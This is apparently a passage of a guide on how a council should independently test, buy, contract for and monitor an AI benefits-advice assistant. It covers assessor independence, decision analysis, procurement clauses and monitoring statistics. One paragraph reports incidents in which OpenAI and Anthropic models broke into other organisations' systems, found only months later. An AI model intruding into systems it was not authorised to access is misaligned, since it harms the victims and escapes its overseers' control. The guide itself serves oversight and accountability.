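Developers can give assessors expertise and access that a group of councils can't. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers' staff know the systems best and that outside assessors can work with them before release. An assessor who joins early can suggest a better test while there is still time to run it. Some tests also require a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which a developer may share only with assessors who have strong security.

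There are also few qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of leading models at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. If none of them could accept money from developers, they might run fewer tests, and some problems would be found only after customers had started using a model.

This is a good argument for letting developers contribute money and access, but a weaker one for letting them choose the assessor or control the report. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists independent judgement as a feature of a good assessment and calls for sustainable funding, but it doesn't set rules on payment.

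Buyers should also check what outside experts did. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "supplementation" for when a developer brings in specialists to design tests for its internal use. This can make a product safer, but the specialists aren't necessarily checking the developer's claims. A vendor that advertises "testing by external experts" may mean only supplementation.

#### Rules for auditors

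Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules for audits of leading developers, based on those in fields such as finance and aviation. They also explain why some of the rules are harder to follow in AI.

| Proposed rule | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|
| Lead auditors own no shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs | Many experts have shares, and former staff of private companies may be unable to sell quickly |
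| An auditor doesn't depend heavily on one client | There are few leading developers, so the limits of 10% or 15% of income used elsewhere may be too strict |
| Auditors keep audits strictly separate from consulting | The same few experts may be in demand for both |
| People wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction | A long wait could exclude too many experts, so recent staff might do a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit |
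| The fee doesn't depend on the findings | The auditor may still hope for another contract |
| Contracts follow standard terms | Developers now negotiate most contracts privately |

They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Because a ban on payment by results doesn't solve the problem of repeat contracts, they call for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

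The proposal also has interested parties behind it, since its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all get more work if audits became standard. This is a reason to look carefully at how much auditing the paper recommends, but not to reject the rules, most of which would make the auditors' own work more difficult.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would create licensed verification organisations outside the developers. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of verification. The article's main example is a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found its three cases only when it went back through its records months later. Freedman and Hadfield argue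 that the public knows about such failures only because the companies disclosed them. However, security staff at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked, also noticed suspicious activity. A licence could set minimum standards for verifiers, but they could still come to depend on a few large clients unless the law also dealt with how they are paid.

### Interests inside the council

A buyer's own staff can want a purchase to succeed or fail. Our council's finance director may already have put the expected savings into next year's budget. The manager who proposed the assistant may hope for promotion if it works. A consultant who helps write the tender may also earn a fee from the vendor for installing the product. Advisers may want the assistant to fail because they fear for their jobs, and the specialists who mark their replies may sympathise with them.

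Small biases matter because serious errors are rare. The assistant made 18 and the advisers made 30. If sympathetic specialists had excused six of the advisers' errors, the advisers' total would have fallen to 24 and p would have risen from 0.11 to about 0.44. The assistant's modest advantage would then have looked like little more than chance. The council therefore hid the authors' names from the specialists, and for the same reason it could reasonably ask another council's staff to settle disputed answers.

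The council needs people who understand benefits and people who know the budget, so it can't exclude everyone with an interest. It can adapt NICE's three responses. Anyone who could gain financially from the choice of product should have no part in the assessment. The manager who proposed the assistant can explain how it would work but shouldn't mark answers, grade the evidence or vote on the recommendation. People with minor interests can take part once the council has recorded those interests. Someone outside the project, such as the council's head of legal services, should make these decisions and publish them with the report.

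### A declaration form

Each person's answers cover the past three years and anything already planned. "The companies" means the vendor, the developer and their direct competitors. Anyone with nothing to declare writes "none", so that the council knows they didn't skip the question.

**For assessors**

1. Have you or your employer received money, free model access or computing credits from the companies? Give the amounts and the share of your employer's income.
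2. Do you or a close relative own shares, options or any other stake in them?
3. Have you worked for them, or discussed a future job?
4. Did you help to design or improve the product, or have you published an opinion on it?
5. Who chose the questions and methods, and did any of the companies see the test questions beforehand?
6. Can any of the companies end your access, see the results early, or delay, change or block your report?

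**For the council's staff, councillors and consultants**

1. Have you or a close relative received pay, gifts, travel or hospitality from the companies, or do either of you own a stake in them?
2. Have you or a close relative worked for them, or discussed a future job?
3. Could the purchase affect your job, pay, budget or chance of promotion?
4. Did you propose the product, or have you publicly supported or opposed it?
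5. Do you manage, or work closely with, anyone whose work the assistant might replace?

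## Deciding whether to buy and on what terms

The council's test refuted the vendor's claim, but the assistant may still be worth buying. The vendor promised fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 answers. The council found 3, but its own advisers made 5. If the council rejected the assistant because the vendor had overstated its safety, residents would probably get about 80 more seriously wrong answers a month than with it. A vendor can also make a true claim about a product that does worse than the buyer's own staff.

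The false claim is still a reason for the council to give less weight to the vendor's other unchecked claims, such as how the product protects residents' data. The council should also ask the vendor to correct its brochure, because other councils may be relying on it. The council can consider a product that missed the 1 in 1,000 threshold without lowering its standards, because it had included a comparison between the product and its own advisers in the scope before testing anything.

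### Four possible decisions

NICE chooses between four recommendations, and a council can adapt each of them. One is conditional purchase, in which a buyer uses a product for a fixed period while someone fills specified gaps in the evidence.

| Decision | When NICE chooses it | What the council would do |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | There is enough evidence of benefit and value for money | Buy the assistant for general use, with routine checks |
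| Adopt on conditions | The product has plausible potential, the risks are manageable and further evidence can fill the gaps | Sign a short contract and collect the missing evidence |
| Use in research only | The evidence is absent, weak or too uncertain | Run the assistant in silent mode only |
| Reject | The benefits are unlikely to appear even with more evidence | Keep the current service |

NICE considers a product's effect on the NHS's resources as well as the risk to patients, and it may want stronger evidence when the effect on resources would be large.

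How easily the buyer can reverse its decision also matters. NICE wants more confidence in a product's value if early use involves large costs that the health service couldn't recover. For our council, the licence fee may be less of a problem than redundancies. If the council dismissed half its advisers and then found the assistant was unsafe, it would need months to recruit and train replacements.

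Conditional purchase makes sense only if the missing evidence will arrive. For products on the early-use route, NICE lists the evidence gaps that matter most to its next decision and can normally be filled within three years. Hospitals should use the product only while that work is going on. NICE also considers whether studies already under way would fill the gaps even if it made no recommendation. If a neighbouring council were about to publish a large test of the same assistant, our council might do better to wait for the results.

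### What more evidence would be worth

A buyer can estimate whether more evidence is worth waiting for by comparing what it would gain on average by deciding now with what it would gain on average if it knew the truth first. Health economists call the difference the expected value of perfect information. No real study provides perfect information, so the difference is the most that further research could be worth for the decision.

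The council estimates that a serious error costs a resident £1,000 on average. For now it leaves out licence fees and staff savings. At an error rate of 0.5%, its advisers would make 200 serious errors in 40,000 answers a month, costing residents £200,000.

The council thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant's error rate in use will be 0.3%, as in the test, and a 10% chance that it will be 0.6%. The higher rate is above the plausible range from the test, but the council includes it because live use may differ from silent mode. For example, residents may ask confusing follow-up questions, or the vendor may change the model.

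| | Rate in use is 0.3% (90% chance) | Rate in use is 0.6% (10% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors a month | 120 | 240 | 132 |
| Gain from buying | £80,000 | −£40,000 | £68,000 |
| Gain from keeping the advisers | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Gain if the council knew the rate first | £80,000 | £0 | £72,000 |

The average gain from buying is 0.9 × £80,000 − 0.1 × £40,000 = £68,000 a month. With perfect information, the council would buy only if the rate was 0.3%, and its average gain would be 0.9 × £80,000 = £72,000 a month. Knowing the rate is therefore worth £4,000 a month. The value is this low because there is only a 10% chance that knowing the rate would change the decision and avoid a £40,000 loss.

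Waiting for that knowledge would cost £68,000 a month. Over a year, the council would gain £816,000 on average by buying now and £792,000 by waiting a month to learn the rate for certain. Waiting a month would gain it more only if it expected to use the assistant for more than 18 months.

A real study would take longer. The larger test the council considered earlier would need more than 2,500 hours of marking, which would take three specialists over five months if each marked for 150 hours a month. Even if the test removed all doubt, a delay that long would be worthwhile only if the council kept the assistant for at least seven and a half years. Some doubt would remain, because a test in silent mode can't show what happens when residents talk to the assistant.

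The council can get some of the same benefit by buying now, measuring the rate in use, and leaving after six months if the rate is 0.6%. This raises its average gain over the year from £816,000 to £840,000, which is half the increase that perfect information at the start would have given.

The answer would have been different before the council did its own test. Suppose the council had only the vendor's evidence and thought rates of 0.3% and 1% equally likely. Buying would then have lost £60,000 a month on average, so the council should have kept the advisers for the time being. Perfect information would have been worth £40,000 a month, ten times as much as it is now, and waiting for it would have lost the council nothing on average. The council's test took 1,000 hours of marking, which cost £40,000 at £40 an hour. Research was a good investment at that point because the results could easily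 change the decision.

### What would reverse the result

NICE uses the term "switching value" for the value of an input at which the decision would change. It recommends looking for switching values for products likely to go through many versions, because a buyer can then tell how much worse a new version could get before it stopped being worth having. Each row of this table changes one assumption and holds the others fixed.

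| Assumption | Value in the example | Buying stops paying when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant's rate is 0.6% | 10% | Above 67% |
| The higher of the assistant's two possible rates | 0.6% | Above 2.3% |
| The advisers' rate | 0.5% | Below 0.33% |
| Average cost of the assistant's errors, if an adviser's cost £1,000 | £1,000 | Above about £1,515 |
| Monthly cost of running the assistant, less staff savings | £0 | Above £68,000 |
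| Extra catastrophic errors a month, at £50,000 each | 0 | Above 1.36 |

The council's estimate of its advisers' error rate is uncertain, since the test left rates as low as 0.34% plausible. At that rate, the gain from buying would shrink to £4,000 a month. The assistant's errors could also cost more than the advisers' do, because an adviser who realises her mistake can phone the resident the same day, while the assistant won't normally detect its own mistakes.

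The running costs could be substantial too. Hill and colleagues warn that buying an AI product, connecting it to existing systems, keeping it secure and continuing to check it can take a lot of work, and that the amount varies between sites. The council should get a quotation for the licence and add the cost of its own staff's time before relying on the £68,000.

Rare catastrophic errors are the most serious weakness in the calculation. A family might lose its home, for example, because the assistant told a parent to ignore a letter from the court. If such an error costs £50,000, the whole gain is lost if the assistant makes just 1.36 more of them a month than the advisers do, or about 1 in every 29,000 answers. Even if none of the 18 errors in the council's test was catastrophic, a sample of 6,000 answers rules out only rates above 1 in 2,000, or 20 a month. To rule out a rate of 1 in 29,000,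 specialists would have to spend more than 7,000 hours marking about 88,000 answers and find no catastrophic errors.

The assistant can also repeat one mistake many times. An adviser who misremembers an appeal deadline misleads only the people she talks to. If a faulty update made the assistant give the wrong deadline to everyone who asked, and 1 enquiry in 100 was about appeals, 400 residents would get the wrong date in a month. If each lost £1,000, the total loss would be £400,000, or nearly six months of the expected gain.

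The council can't afford to test for errors this rare, so it has to limit the damage they could do.

### The council's decision

The council decides to buy the assistant on a conditional 12-month contract, which it can leave after six months. Questions about appeals, evictions and accusations of fraud will go straight to an adviser. If those make up 5% of enquiries, advisers will handle 2,000 a month and the assistant 38,000. This gives up a little of the expected gain but keeps the assistant away from questions where a single wrong answer could do the most harm.

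NICE sometimes recommends introducing a product in phases, starting with the patients who are likely to benefit most. The council will start with enquiries in English, which made up nearly all of its random sample, and add each further language once it has separate results for that language. It also won't make any advisers redundant during the year, so it will be able to take all the enquiries back if something goes wrong. The finance director will therefore have to remove the expected savings from the budget.

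### Turning the decision into contract terms

NICE warns hospitals that its recommendation may change once the new evidence is in, and advises them to consider this when negotiating contract length and licence costs. Hill and colleagues also want recommendations to apply only to a specific version, configuration and use, with criteria for stopping. A council can put the same limits in its contract.

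| Term | What the council asks for |
|---|---|
| Version and use | The contract names the model version, instructions, documents and filters that the council tested, and the topics that go to advisers |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any planned change to these, and access to the new version while the old one is still running |
| Testing and publication | The council can test the live product whenever it likes and publish the results |
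| Logs | The council can retrieve every enquiry and answer, with the date, version and documents used |
| Incidents | The vendor reports serious errors within 72 hours of learning of them, including errors at other councils |
| Remedies | The council can suspend the assistant at once and pays nothing while it is suspended |
| Exit | The council can leave after six months, take its logs and get written proof that the vendor has deleted its data |

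A promise of "high accuracy" would be hard to enforce, so the contract needs a number and a way to measure it. The vendor and the council could agree that benefits specialists will mark a random sample of 3,000 answers, using the definition of a serious error from the council's protocol. If they find 15 or more serious errors (0.5%, the rate the council measured for its advisers), the council can suspend the assistant until the vendor has fixed the problem and passed a new test at its own expense.

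The trigger for suspending the assistant has to allow for chance. If the assistant's true error rate is still 0.3%, the specialists will find 15 or more errors only about 4% of the time. If the rate is 0.6%, they will find that many about 79% of the time. A trigger of 10 errors would catch more bad versions, but it would also suspend an assistant with a true rate of 0.3% about 41% of the time, and few vendors would accept that.

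Suspension and termination need different rules. The council must be able to suspend the assistant immediately, because residents would otherwise keep getting wrong answers while the council and the vendor argued. Ending the contract is less urgent, so the vendor can reasonably ask for written notice and time to fix the problem. A June 2026 draft of the US government's AI clause included this protection for contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

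The council should also try out these rights before it signs. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends running a test on the live product and retrieving a sample record during the pilot. A vendor may agree to provide logs and only later discover that its software doesn't record which documents the assistant used.

### Public procurement rules in the US, EU and UK

The US has the most specific rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, issued a standard clause for contracts involving large language models. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. It departs from GSA's existing regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A vendor therefore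 couldn't use its standard terms to forbid the tests the clause allows.

The EU has model clauses that public buyers can choose to use. The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is a working document rather than an official position. The table compares it with the GSA clause, using details from *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Zava, Wiley and Will, 2026).

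| Subject | US: GSA clause | EU: model clauses for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the model perform worse or weakens its safeguards | Updated documents and a new assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| Testing | The government can run automated tests on the system as its staff use it | The supplier tests against measures and thresholds set beforehand, in the buyer's own setting if asked |
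| Audit | Contractors document their checks on subcontractors | The buyer can audit once a year and after a substantial modification, and publish the conclusions |
| Logs | A summary of the system's recorded steps and sources, where it records them | Automatic logs, which the supplier keeps and hands over at the end |
| Problems | Notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause | Immediate correction if the system no longer meets the terms |
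| Remedies | The government can suspend use at any time | The supplier is in default if it misses the buyer's deadline for fixing faults |
| Exit | Permanent deletion of government data, including models adjusted with it, and a written record | The supplier returns or destroys the buyer's data on request |

Both have gaps that matter to our council. GSA's seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so residents could already have been getting worse advice for weeks. The 72-hour rule covers violations of the clause, and a wrong answer about housing benefit might not be one. A contractor must also make "reasonable efforts" to let the government try a new model alongside the old one before replacing it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Two specialists could mark about 3,600 answers in a month, so 30 days would be just enough for our council to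 repeat its 3,000-answer check.

The contractor may have no control over when a model is withdrawn. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. When a third party withdraws a model in this way, a GSA contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Our vendor could be in the same position, so the council should ask to see the developer's own notice. If the replacement isn't ready in time, the council's advisers will have to take over the model's work.

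GSA also lets the government assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that people could understand "ideological content" very differently. A vendor can't prepare for an undefined standard, and a buyer could use it to reject a supplier for political reasons. Our council's definition of a serious error is narrower and much easier to apply consistently.

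The main gap in the EU clauses is the annex on accuracy, which is deliberately blank and which the buyer has to fill in. Our council could enter the rate it measured and the rule about 15 errors in 3,000. It would also need its own definition of a change, because a vendor could argue that a routine model update isn't a "substantial modification", even if the assistant's advice gets worse. That term covers only changes that the supplier's original assessment didn't foresee and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose.

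In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells considers the 2025 update very minor and says the accompanying commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice. The criticism is fair, because the document asks for thresholds without helping buyers choose them. But a council that has already written a scope and run a test has done much of the work needed to choose them.

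UK councils buy AI under general procurement law. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, the Procurement Act 2023 requires public buyers to publish at least three performance indicators and to report the supplier's results at least once a year. Our council could make the serious error rate one of these indicators, and could do the same voluntarily in a smaller contract. The Act also restricts major changes to a contract after the award, so the council should include its terms on testing, suspension and exit in the tender. Otherwise it may be unable to add them without a new competition.

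### Buyers who can't negotiate

A small school or parish council may be offered only the vendor's standard terms, but it can still look for better ones that someone else has negotiated. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that US federal agencies would get 40% off their use of Claude models with no minimum purchase. A small agency gets the same discount as a large one. British councils could agree on shared terms for price, testing and exit, and refuse to buy separately on worse terms.

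A small buyer can also adapt published clauses, such as the shorter version for AI that isn't high-risk in the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. Even that version may be more than some purchases need, according to the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*. A buyer with time to negotiate only a few points should probably ask for notice of changes, permission to test and a short contract, so that it can find out if the product has become worse and leave.

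If the vendor won't change anything, the buyer can use the product for fewer tasks. A parish council could let an assistant answer questions about opening hours and bin collections, and send every question about money to a person. The council would then need much less evidence, and it wouldn't need the vendor's permission.

Adding human checks is more expensive. If our council's advisers spent two minutes checking each of the 40,000 answers, the work would take more than 1,300 hours a month, or about nine full-time staff. Advisers might also come to trust the assistant too much and approve answers without reading them properly, a tendency known as automation bias. A buyer that relies on such checks should test them by inserting known errors into the drafts and counting how many the staff catch.

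A buyer should refuse if the vendor won't allow a test, no other buyer has published one, and wrong answers could cost people their income. Our council was in that position before its own test, when buying would have lost £60,000 a month on average. A missing exit clause is a weaker reason to refuse. For our council, the right to leave after six months was worth about £24,000 over the year, against an expected gain of £816,000. The council could accept a contract without that right if the rest of the evidence was good and it could still switch the assistant off.

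## Collecting evidence after purchase

The council tested the assistant on 6,000 enquiries, but no resident read its answers. Now that residents are using it, the council can find out how often it makes serious errors in real conversations, in which people ask follow-up questions and leave out details. This is post-market evidence, which a buyer or seller collects once a product is in use. The council needs this evidence to notice quickly if the assistant gets worse, and to decide whether to leave the contract after six months and whether to renew it after 12.

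### How NICE fills the gaps

When NICE allows early use of a product, it publishes an evidence generation plan alongside the guidance. The plan describes the missing evidence and possible ways to collect it, but the company has to design the studies, find hospitals to take part and raise the money. Shortly before the committee first meets, NICE staff consider whether the company could do all this within three years.

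| Time after the guidance | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 months | NICE checks that the company is cooperating and has started work |
| 12 months | NICE can ask for a progress summary and, ideally, the study protocol |
| Every year after that | The company reports on its data collection |
| End of the period | NICE re-evaluates the product for routine use |

Between these checks, the company should tell NICE as soon as possible about any safety concern, any serious risk that the evidence won't arrive as planned, and any change to the product that affects the studies. NICE can withdraw a recommendation at any stage, even if the product hasn't harmed anyone. For example, it can do so if the NHS can't get the product, if NICE can't reach the company, if the company has pulled out, or if there are significant regulatory or safety concerns. It can also do so if the company isn't collecting evidence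 or if the evidence won't fill the most important gaps.

Re-evaluation goes through the same stages as the first assessment. A company that thinks it has enough evidence can ask for an early decision, but NICE may wait for the makers of rival products to finish their studies.

Our council can write a much shorter plan.

| Gap after the silent-mode test | New evidence |
|---|---|
| Error rate in live conversations | Specialists mark 2,000 random answers a month |
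| Comparison with the advisers | Advisers also reply to 1,000 of those enquiries, and specialists mark their replies |
| Languages other than English | Specialists mark a separate sample before the council adds each language |
| Harm to residents | Advisers phone residents who received a seriously wrong answer |

The council could easily forget to keep comparing the assistant with its advisers. Once the assistant handles most enquiries, advisers no longer answer the same ones, so the council has nothing to compare it with. If the council kept comparing the two on 1,000 enquiries a month, it would have 18,000 by the end of the year, including the 6,000 from its test. It had estimated that it needed more than 15,000 to have a good chance of confirming the assistant's advantage.

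The phone calls let advisers correct mistakes before they cost residents money. They also show what share of residents given a wrong answer acted on it, which the council could previously estimate only as between 20% and 80%. If the council reaches 72 of these residents in a year and half of them acted on the advice, the plausible range narrows to between 38% and 62%.

### How conditional schemes have performed

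Germany lets doctors prescribe health apps at the public insurers' expense. An app without proof of benefit can join the official list provisionally if early data look promising. Its maker then has 12 months to prove the benefit, and the regulator can extend this to 24. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, can pay for a treatment on condition that patients take part in a study or a registry, an arrangement called coverage with evidence development.

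| | Germany, September 2020 to December 2025 | US, 2005 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products or treatments accepted on conditions | 60 | 27 |
| Conditions lifted | 34 | 4 |
| Listing or national coverage withdrawn | 16 | 2 |
| Still under conditions | 10 | 21 |

The German figures come from the insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026). Of the 50 provisional listings that had reached a decision, 68% became permanent, though one in five of those apps kept its place only with limits on its original use. Another 14 apps had proof from the start. *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen aus regulatorischer Sicht* (Strauch and Broich, 2025), by two employees of the regulator, gives a success rate of about 74% for provisional listings. It appeared before the end of a year in which seven apps lost their listing, which may explain the difference.

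The insurers want to abolish provisional listing because they pay for apps that may not work. The medical technology association BVMed points out in its *Stellungnahme DiGA-Bericht 2025 des GKV-SV* that companies must already show plausible signs of benefit to get on the list. Both sides have money at stake, but BVMed's point makes the results more informative, because all 60 apps had looked promising enough to try and roughly a third of those that reached a decision still failed to prove their benefit. A council that buys an AI product on conditions should expect that it may have to give the product up.

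The US scheme has rarely led to a decision. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022) found that Medicare took between 4 and 12 years to lift the conditions on the four successful treatments, and 10 and 13 years to withdraw national coverage from the other two. Medicare has covered heart valve replacement through a catheter, which avoids open-heart surgery, under conditions since 2012 (Cardiac Interventions Today, *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR*). It did not propose lifting them for patients with symptoms until June 2026 (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026).

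Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, followed 116 studies that Medicare had approved. By July 2023 researchers had completed 32 and reported results from 57, including some still in progress. The studies produced 556 publications, and guidelines for doctors cited many of them. Doctors have therefore learned a good deal from the scheme, even though Medicare has seldom used the results to end the conditions on coverage.

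England's Cancer Drugs Fund was set up to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, but it began without a good plan for learning from their use. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) reported that the fund had cost £968 million by March 2015, and that the government lacked the data to evaluate its effect on patients. *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined the trials behind 47 approved uses and found that only 18 (38%) had trials showing a statistically significant improvement in survival. Since 2016 the fund has paid for promising drugs for a limited time while companies collect agreed data, after which NICE decides again. Hill and colleagues suggest this later version as a model for AI products.

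### Why studies stall and products stay

Medicare agreed in 2011 to pay for home oxygen for cluster headaches if patients joined a study, but nobody ever set one up. Oxygen promised little profit, so no company had much reason to pay for a trial, and Medicare gave up after ten years. Zeitler and colleagues found several similar weaknesses across the scheme. Medicare set no timetable for reconsidering its decisions and often didn't establish who would pay for the research. For some treatments, no company, patient group or research community was keen to get an answer.

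Collecting data can be a burden even when everyone supports the study. US hospitals sent data on implanted heart defibrillators to a national registry for more than 12 years. The registry never became part of their normal work, so hospitals had a strong reason to stop once Medicare stopped requiring the data in 2018. The council should therefore draw its sample automatically from the assistant's logs and include time for marking in the specialists' work plans.

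NICE has had trouble with reviews too. Its guidance on drugs often used to promise a review after a set period, but Hill and colleagues say that NICE relatively rarely carried one out. Reviews competed with new work for staff time. Registry data also often went unanalysed, which made it hard to know whether they contained important new evidence.

A maker may fight the withdrawal of its product, as happened with a German migraine app. The regulator provisionally listed sinCephalea in October 2022 and removed it two years later because it saw no proof of benefit. The maker went to court, and a judge ordered the regulator to put the app back while the case continued. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025. By then insurers had been paying €690 per prescription for more than two years, and they kept paying until a higher court allowed the regulator to remove the app in January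 2026. GKV-Spitzenverband puts the possible refunds at more than €10 million and doesn't expect to recover them.

German insurers can't reclaim what they pay in an app's first year, even if the app later fails. They have spent nearly €8 million this way. They can demand refunds for later months, but nine manufacturers had reported insolvency by the end of 2025. Our council should therefore pay monthly in arrears, so that it has little to recover if the vendor becomes insolvent.

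The council can also make withdrawal the default by having the contract end after 12 months unless councillors vote to renew it. The contract then lapses if the evidence is missing, whereas with automatic renewal someone would have to gather the evidence and successfully make the case for cancelling. The vendor may present a conditional purchase as an endorsement. GKV-Spitzenverband complains that some makers of provisionally listed apps already advertise "clinically confirmed" effectiveness. The council should require its approval for any advertisement that mentions the purchase.

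### Why evidence about AI goes out of date

A drug normally stays the same, but evidence about it can lose relevance when doctors start to treat different patients or a better rival appears. An AI product can itself change under the same name. The developer may update the model, or the vendor may rewrite the product's instructions, replace documents or adjust filters. Hill and colleagues add that the buyer's staff can change a system by configuring it differently. In our council, someone might upload a new leaflet about housing benefit without realising that it contradicts an older one.

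Some evidence goes out of date because the product isn't updated when the facts change. Benefit rates usually go up every April. If the assistant still has last year's rates, it will give wrong answers to questions it answered correctly in the council's test.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Half the numbers were prime, so the June version did about as well as random guessing. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly also fell, from 21% to 5%, a change that a safety team might have welcomed.

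In another test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, not because it had become worse at programming. A programmer could delete the marks in seconds, but software that ran the code automatically would have failed. These models are long obsolete, but the results still show why buyers should test an update in their own system. A change that is harmless in one product can break another, and a general benchmark may not show which products are affected.

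### Planning for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure for medical devices that their makers expect to update. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes which changes it expects, how it will test them and assess their effect on safety, and what standard the updated device must meet. Hill and colleagues recommend that NICE ask AI companies for a similar plan. NICE wouldn't approve the plan, but its committees could use it to decide which changes should lead to a new assessment.

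Deciding which changes are important enough to review is hard. If every small edit leads to a long review, vendors have a reason to make changes without reporting them, but if the rule is very loose, a vendor can transform a product without anyone checking it. Small changes also add up. Hill and colleagues describe a system whose monthly updates each seem low risk but together alter its accuracy or how much staff rely on it.

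Hill and colleagues propose a short list of review triggers, which are changes or events that reopen the assessment. The triggers include changes to the product's purpose, users, setting, degree of autonomy, connections to other software and safeguards. Evidence from use can also trigger a review, for example a new safety problem, poor results for one group of people or a clear rise in costs. Hill and colleagues also propose when to stop using a product, such as after a formal safety warning or when nobody has done the agreed monitoring.

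For our council, the plan could look like this.

| Change | Check before residents use the new version |
|---|---|
| New benefit rates or a corrected document | Control questions on that subject |
| New instructions or filters | All the control questions, and 300 marked answers |
| New model | 3,000 marked answers, with the old version still running |
| Permission to alter residents' claims | A new scope and a new assessment |

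Marking 300 answers can reveal only a large deterioration. Suppose the council stops the change if it finds four or more serious errors. It would wrongly stop the change about 1% of the time if the assistant's error rate were still 0.3%, and would stop it about 85% of the time if the rate had risen to 2%. The council would usually miss a rise from 0.3% to 0.6%, so it still needs its monthly sample.

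Regular reviews are also useful in case nobody notices a trigger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that uses both. The developer repeats its full assessment of catastrophic risks whenever a model changes materially and, with a few exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. Our council will review the assistant after five months, even if it has found no problem, so that it has time to use its right to leave after six.

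### The council's monthly check

Each month, the council draws 2,000 of the assistant's 38,000 answers at random for specialists to check. If the rate of serious errors is still 0.3%, they will find six on average. They will find more in some months by chance, so the council sets the threshold for an alarm at 13.

When errors are rare and independent, the number found in a month roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the average number, the chance of finding exactly k errors is:

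P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

To find the chance of an alarm, the council adds up the chances of finding 0 to 12 errors and subtracts the total from 1. With an average of 6 errors, false alarms should occur in about 1% of months. If the error rate doubles to 0.6%, the average becomes 12 and the chance of an alarm rises to 42%. The chance of at least one alarm within three months is then 1 − 0.576³, or 81%.

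Monitoring detects the most damaging increases in the error rate faster than moderate ones. If the rate doubled to 0.6%, the council would have a 42% chance of noticing, but the assistant would make only about 38 more serious errors a month than the advisers would on the same enquiries. If the rate rose to 1%, the council would have a 96% chance of an alarm in the first month.

It could notice sooner by marking more answers.

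| Random answers marked each month | Marking time | Alarm at | False alarms per month | Doubled rate caught in one month | Caught within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 8 errors | 1.2% | 26% | 59% |
| 2,000 | 167 hours | 13 errors | 0.9% | 42% | 81% |
| 4,000 | 333 hours | 21 errors | 1.2% | 76% | 99% |

Marking 4,000 answers a month instead of 2,000 would cost an extra £80,000 a year at £40 an hour, and would bring the alarm forward by about a month on average. At £1,000 per serious error, that month is worth about £38,000 each time the error rate doubles, so the larger sample would pay for itself only if the rate doubled more than about twice a year. The council would do better to mark 2,000 answers in a normal month and 4,000 in the month after a major update.

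The council can also add up the serious errors in the answers it has already marked over the last three months. It would expect 18 if the error rate had not changed. If it raises an alarm at 29, it has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a rate that has been double for all three months. This costs almost nothing, so the council uses it alongside the monthly alarm.

#### Looking where errors are likely

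Suppose the council learns that half of all serious errors come from the 10% of enquiries that involve a change in income. The error rate for those enquiries is 1.5%, so specialists who mark 1,000 of them a month would expect to find 15 serious errors. If the council set its alarm at 25 errors, it would have an 84% chance of noticing in the first month that the rate had doubled. The marking would take half as long as it does for the council's normal sample.

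If the council checked only the difficult enquiries, it would miss new problems elsewhere. It could split its 2,000 answers equally between a random sample and a targeted one. If the error rate then doubled only among the enquiries not targeted, the random half would raise an alarm in 9% of months, compared with 12% for the full random sample. That loss is small, and the targeted half would give the council a much better chance of finding problems where errors are most common. Simply combining the two halves would overstate the overall error rate, because the targeted half contains too many difficult enquiries.

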